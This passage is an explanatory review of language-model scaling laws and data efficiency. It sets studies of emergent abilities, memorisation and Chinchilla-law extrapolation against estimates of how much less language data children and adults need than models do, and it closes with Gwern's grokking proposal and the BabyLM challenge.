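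More text can close the gap in loss only if the lowest loss the small model could reach with unlimited text is below the larger model's actual loss. Under the Chinchilla law with its published constants, a model needs at least about 3 billion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss with unlimited text, or about 11 billion with the corrected constants. This assumes that the law still holds with unlimited text. Huang and colleagues say it may not, so they use the argument only to motivate their experiments.

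A small model that never learns a rare task from one mixture of text could learn it if developers included more examples of the task. The team suggests that this may be cheaper than building a larger model.

An earlier paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), seems to point the other way. Du, Zeng and colleagues found that models with equal loss do equally well on practical tests, whatever their size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the three models fell on the same curve, as did 28 smaller training runs with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens.

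Some of the curves were smooth, but on two broad exams and two sets of maths word problems, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. A larger model reaches that loss after fewer tokens, so it can seem to have an ability that smaller models lack, when the smaller models just haven't reached it yet.

The two studies agree that models of every size eventually learn common tasks. They can differ on tasks with enough utility for the larger model to retain but too little for the smaller one. In Huang's runs, model size already mattered for the comparison task at ten examples per batch, or about 2.4 per million tokens. For addition, it mattered even at the highest frequency tested.

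Average loss would not reveal a difference on a task this rare. The comparison task has two possible answers, so a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69 nats on the answer, and one that has mastered the task has a loss near zero. At 2.4 examples per million tokens, mastering the task lowers the average loss by less than 0.000002 nats, so two models could have the same loss to five decimal places even if only one of them could do the task.

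The findings may be compatible even for rare tasks. Huang and colleagues found that models learn tasks roughly from most to least frequent, so a large model stopped early, at a small model's final loss, might have learned much the same tasks. The difference would appear only as the large model continued training. Neither team tested this by comparing rare tasks in models with equal loss. Du and colleagues tested no model below 300 million parameters, and Huang and colleagues tested none above 4 billion, so the studies overlap only between those sizes.

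### How many exposures a model needs

If larger models retain more between examples, they should also need fewer exposures to remember a particular item. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) measured how many times a passage had to appear in training before a model could reproduce much of it word for word. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about 64 exposures, a 3-billion-parameter model about 32 and an 8-billion-parameter model about 16.

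The paper extrapolates to two or three exposures for a 70-billion-parameter model, although continuing the trend from 1 to 8 billion parameters would give a figure closer to four. This evidence concerns memorization of exact wording, and a model can learn a fact without being able to recite the passage that contained it.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to produce the address of the right web page for a search query, which is a test closer to factual memory. After two exposures to each pair of query and page, a 14-billion-parameter model ranked the right page first for 64.3% of the pairs it had trained on. A 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 67.4%, but needed 16 exposures. The smaller model used eight times as many exposures but only a quarter of the computation.

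The small model's accuracy on new queries for the same collection of pages fell with repetition, from 17.9% after two exposures to 14.5% after 16, barely above the 13.7% it had before training on any of the pairs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 22.1% after two exposures.

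## Whether larger models would match human learners

A person learns to speak, read and reason from a tiny fraction of the text that developers use to train a language model. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so a large enough model might need about as few as a person does. How plausible this is depends first on how much more text current models need than people do.

### Estimates of the gap

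In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that a child hears at most about 1 million words a month, or 60 million by age five and roughly 200 million by age 20. Heavy reading could double the adult's total. Children who hear little speech get perhaps 100,000 words a month, or about 6 million by age five. Models of the time trained on around a trillion tokens. Frank put the gap at up to five orders of magnitude for children and at least three for the most literate adults.

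Models have since trained on much more text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumed that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. On these figures, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as many as a person, and one trained on 100 trillion gets 500,000 times as many. Patel counts each word as one token. At 1.4 tokens per word, the ratios would be a little under a third smaller.

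These ratios compare how much text each learner received, not how much each would need to perform equally well. Models also learn far more facts than any person, so they use some of their text to learn things that people never do.

The choice of test can even reverse the comparison. The essayist Gwern (2024) notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, already seems to predict the next token better than people do, yet does much worse on most practical tests. If the comparison used loss, people would fall short. Frank adds that researchers often give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of support. He still expects a gap under fairer testing, because adults pass most of the tests used on models after far less exposure to language than models have.

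### Comparing people with trained models

In online discussions of GPT-3, some people argued that human learning should not be compared with a model's initial training, as it usually is, because an adult who learns a new task from a few examples already has decades of experience. They thought the adult should instead be compared with a trained model learning a task from its prompt, which GPT-3 could often do from a handful of examples. On this view, models learn inefficiently in their initial training but may be about as efficient as people afterwards. Gwern cites similar cases, including an experiment in which models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book.

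However, a model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone. Giving it a lasting skill takes more training, which Patel argues is also very inefficient. By his account, each skill takes hundreds of human experts to write examples and grading criteria, and the model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. If he is right, a model's earlier training doesn't let it acquire lasting skills as quickly as an educated person does, even if it learns quickly from a prompt.

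### The size of the brain

The argument for scale starts from the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel, who presents this argument to reject it, estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger than these models. It would also be very far from compute-optimal, with only two tokens of language for every million synapses. One might expect this of a learner whose lifetime limits its amount of data more tightly than its size.

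The equivalence between synapses and parameters is little more than a guess. Gwern calls the figure of 100 trillion extremely loose and notes that, on some readings of neuroscience, one synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters. But people can lose a large part of the brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well, which suggests that much of the brain's capacity may be spare. The true ratio could be far above or below 20.

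### What unlimited size would save

Patel replies that the exact ratio hardly matters, because even a model of unlimited size would reduce the text needed by only about a factor of ten. He gets this from the Chinchilla law, in which loss is E + S + T, where S = A/N^α is the size term and T = B/D^β is the data term.

With a fixed amount of computation, making a model 1% larger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. This lowers S by α percent and raises T by β percent. At the compute-optimal size the two changes cancel out, so

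α × S = β × T

and S equals (β/α) × T. The loss above E is then T × (1 + β/α). A model of unlimited size has no size term, so it can reach the same loss with a data term that is 1 + β/α times larger. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the number of tokens falls by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Under the published Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, increasing a compute-optimal model's size without limit would reduce the text it needs to reach the same loss by a factor of at most 8.5. The corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues lower this limit to 7.1. Each limit applies to compute-optimal models of any size. Growing such a model only 20-fold, from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion, would reduce the text it needs by a factor of about 4.5, or 4.1 with the corrected exponents.

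By the published constants, even a model of unlimited size would have a loss of 3.64 nats after reading 200 million tokens once. A compute-optimal model with about 70 million parameters, only about half the size of the smallest model in the GPT-3 paper, would reach the same loss on 1.7 billion tokens. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

### Testing the calculation

The saving from unlimited size is largest for small models trained far past the compute-optimal point, because size is the main limit on their loss. The table gives the saving for three starting points. The last uses Patel's estimate of a leading model's size and 100 trillion tokens of text.

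| Starting model | Saving, published constants | Saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Any compute-optimal model | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 55 | 166 |
| 5 trillion parameters, 100 trillion tokens | 3.3 | 8.3 |

Even the largest saving from increasing model size would leave most of the gap between models and human learners. A model of unlimited size would still need 90 billion tokens to match the 8-billion-parameter model, or 270 billion using the published constants. Both figures are at least 450 times what a person receives.

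Different constants in the scaling law would not make the argument for scale work, as long as the law keeps its form. If the two exponents are equal, enlarging a compute-optimal model can reduce the training tokens it needs by at most a factor of 2^(1/β). For this factor to reach 50,000, both exponents would have to be about 0.064, roughly a fifth of the fitted values.

The form of the law is a weaker point, because its separate terms for model size and data ignore an interaction between the two. Videau and colleagues found this interaction, and so did Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Predictable Scale*. The second group trained about 1,000 models and fitted a law, Farseer, in which both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term change with model size. Farseer predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, much larger than any used in the fit, to within 0.5%.

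Farseer predicts a larger benefit from model size than the other law does. The table shows how many tokens larger models would need, under each law, to match a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. The two laws were fitted to models trained on different text, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

| Larger model | Tokens needed, Farseer | Tokens needed, published Chinchilla law |
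|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 4.1 billion | 6.7 billion |
| 100 billion parameters | 300 million | 4.5 billion |
| 1 trillion parameters | about 20 | 3.8 billion |

The first row is within the range of model sizes that Li and colleagues tested, and the two laws differ only modestly there. The last row is absurd, since nothing could learn a language from 20 tokens. With unlimited size, Farseer's predicted loss falls almost to zero however little text the model is trained on, so the law gives no usable estimate for a brain-sized model. But Farseer does fit the available runs very well without implying Patel's limit of about ten.

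With other forms of interaction, the saving is still finite. In the law from Videau and colleagues, the extra power k cancels out of the derivation above, so the saving depends only on the exponents of the size and data terms.

Existing training runs can't show which extrapolation is right. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and found versions of the Chinchilla law that fit each set at least as well as the standard fit. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training computation in each set, these versions differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the computation they predicted was needed to reach the same loss. Predicting the performance of a model of unlimited size requires extrapolating much further. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's recommendation for dividing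 computation between model size and training data is robust to changes in the analysis, but that recommendation concerns models near the optimum.

There is also some unfavourable direct evidence from models trained on very little text for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues left five of Hoffmann's runs out of their main fit because the law described them badly. Each had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar computation, which nobody has explained. Hoffmann's runs used at least 5 billion tokens, 25 times Patel's estimate for a person.

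Repeating the text and combining models also help, but not nearly enough to match human learners. With about as much text as a person receives, the best data-efficiency factor was about 5 in Kim and colleagues' estimate and about 13 in Slowrun. Even multiplying 13 by the factor of 8.5 from unlimited model size, which counts part of the benefit of size twice, gives only about 110.

### Evolution, the senses and replay

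Size is only one possible reason for the gap. Frank suggests that evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects and other people, or a brain structure that acquires such knowledge quickly. Either would give a newborn an advantage over an untrained model.

Patel objects that the genome is far too small to store anything like a trained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. But a short set of instructions can shape how a large network learns, and Patel thinks evolution probably found good learning settings and loss functions. This would explain some of the human advantage but give little support to the argument for scale, because a model as large as the brain would not have the brain's learning rules unless developers discovered them.

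People also learn from sight, sound and touch. Patel estimates that this adds tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had only 100 times as much data as a person. He doubts that the extra input matters much, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Gwern agrees and adds that most sensory input is repetitive and easy to predict, so there is less to learn from it than its volume suggests.

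The evidence from deafness and blindness is less clear for language. Gwern says that people with these disabilities often have normal reasoning ability but do much worse on language tasks. Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no count, and signing is itself a full language. Frank also suggests that children benefit from how adults simplify what they say and respond to them in conversation, which word counts don't measure.

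Replay is another possibility. The brain reactivates memories during rest and sleep, so a person may learn from the same experience many times. Training for several epochs is roughly equivalent, but by the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, it can never make a text worth more than 16 times its length. Replay may help people more if they also imagine how events could have gone differently, since this gives them new examples to learn from. Developers can imitate that with generated text, as Kim's team did, but this takes more computation.

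### Gwern's proposal for very large models

Gwern thinks size could matter much more if developers trained models differently. In his view, ordinary training settles on the nearest solution that predicts well, and that solution relies heavily on memorised details and shortcuts. People memorise much less and generalise better.

His main example is grokking, which researchers discovered in small networks trained on arithmetic. Such a network first memorises the training problems and gets almost every new one wrong. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes begins to solve new problems. Strong weight decay makes this more likely because it discourages memorisation.

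Gwern proposes training extremely large models on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with strong regularisation and a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. The high learning rates would push the model out of solutions based on memorisation, and its size would give it smooth paths to a more general solution far from where it started. He expects such a model to perform badly for most of its training. Developers tend to abandon runs that look poor early on, which might be why they have missed the approach.

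If Gwern is right, Patel's calculation would not apply, because a scaling law fitted to one way of training does not limit what another can achieve. But the proposal is speculative, and he rates it "unlikely" to be correct. He suggests testing it by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, then giving them arithmetic and image-classification problems designed so that shortcuts fail.

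The closest evidence comes from Slowrun, which also combined heavy regularisation, a learning rate that rose and fell, and models that were large for their data. But those models were far smaller than the ones Gwern has in mind, and the team measured their loss rather than whether they generalise as people do. Under ordinary training, larger models memorise passages after fewer exposures, so any tendency to memorise less would have to come from the new method and not from size alone.

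### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on no more words than a child might hear. Its organisers estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, and that large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Entrants train models on up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers test the models on grammar and other abilities. The 2026 competition keeps these limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

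The competition gives only indirect evidence about size, because entries also differ in design and in how many times they repeat the text. Larger models need more computation, so if size were decisive, the entries that used the most computation should do best. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that more computation did not always go with better performance. Some entries beat the best methods of earlier years, and the most effective entries changed the model's architecture or training method.

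Experiments that vary model size while holding the training text fixed are more informative. The smallest dataset in the study by Xu and colleagues held about 70 million words, which is within the BabyLM limit. On that dataset, making the model five times larger lowered the loss much less than better regularisation did.
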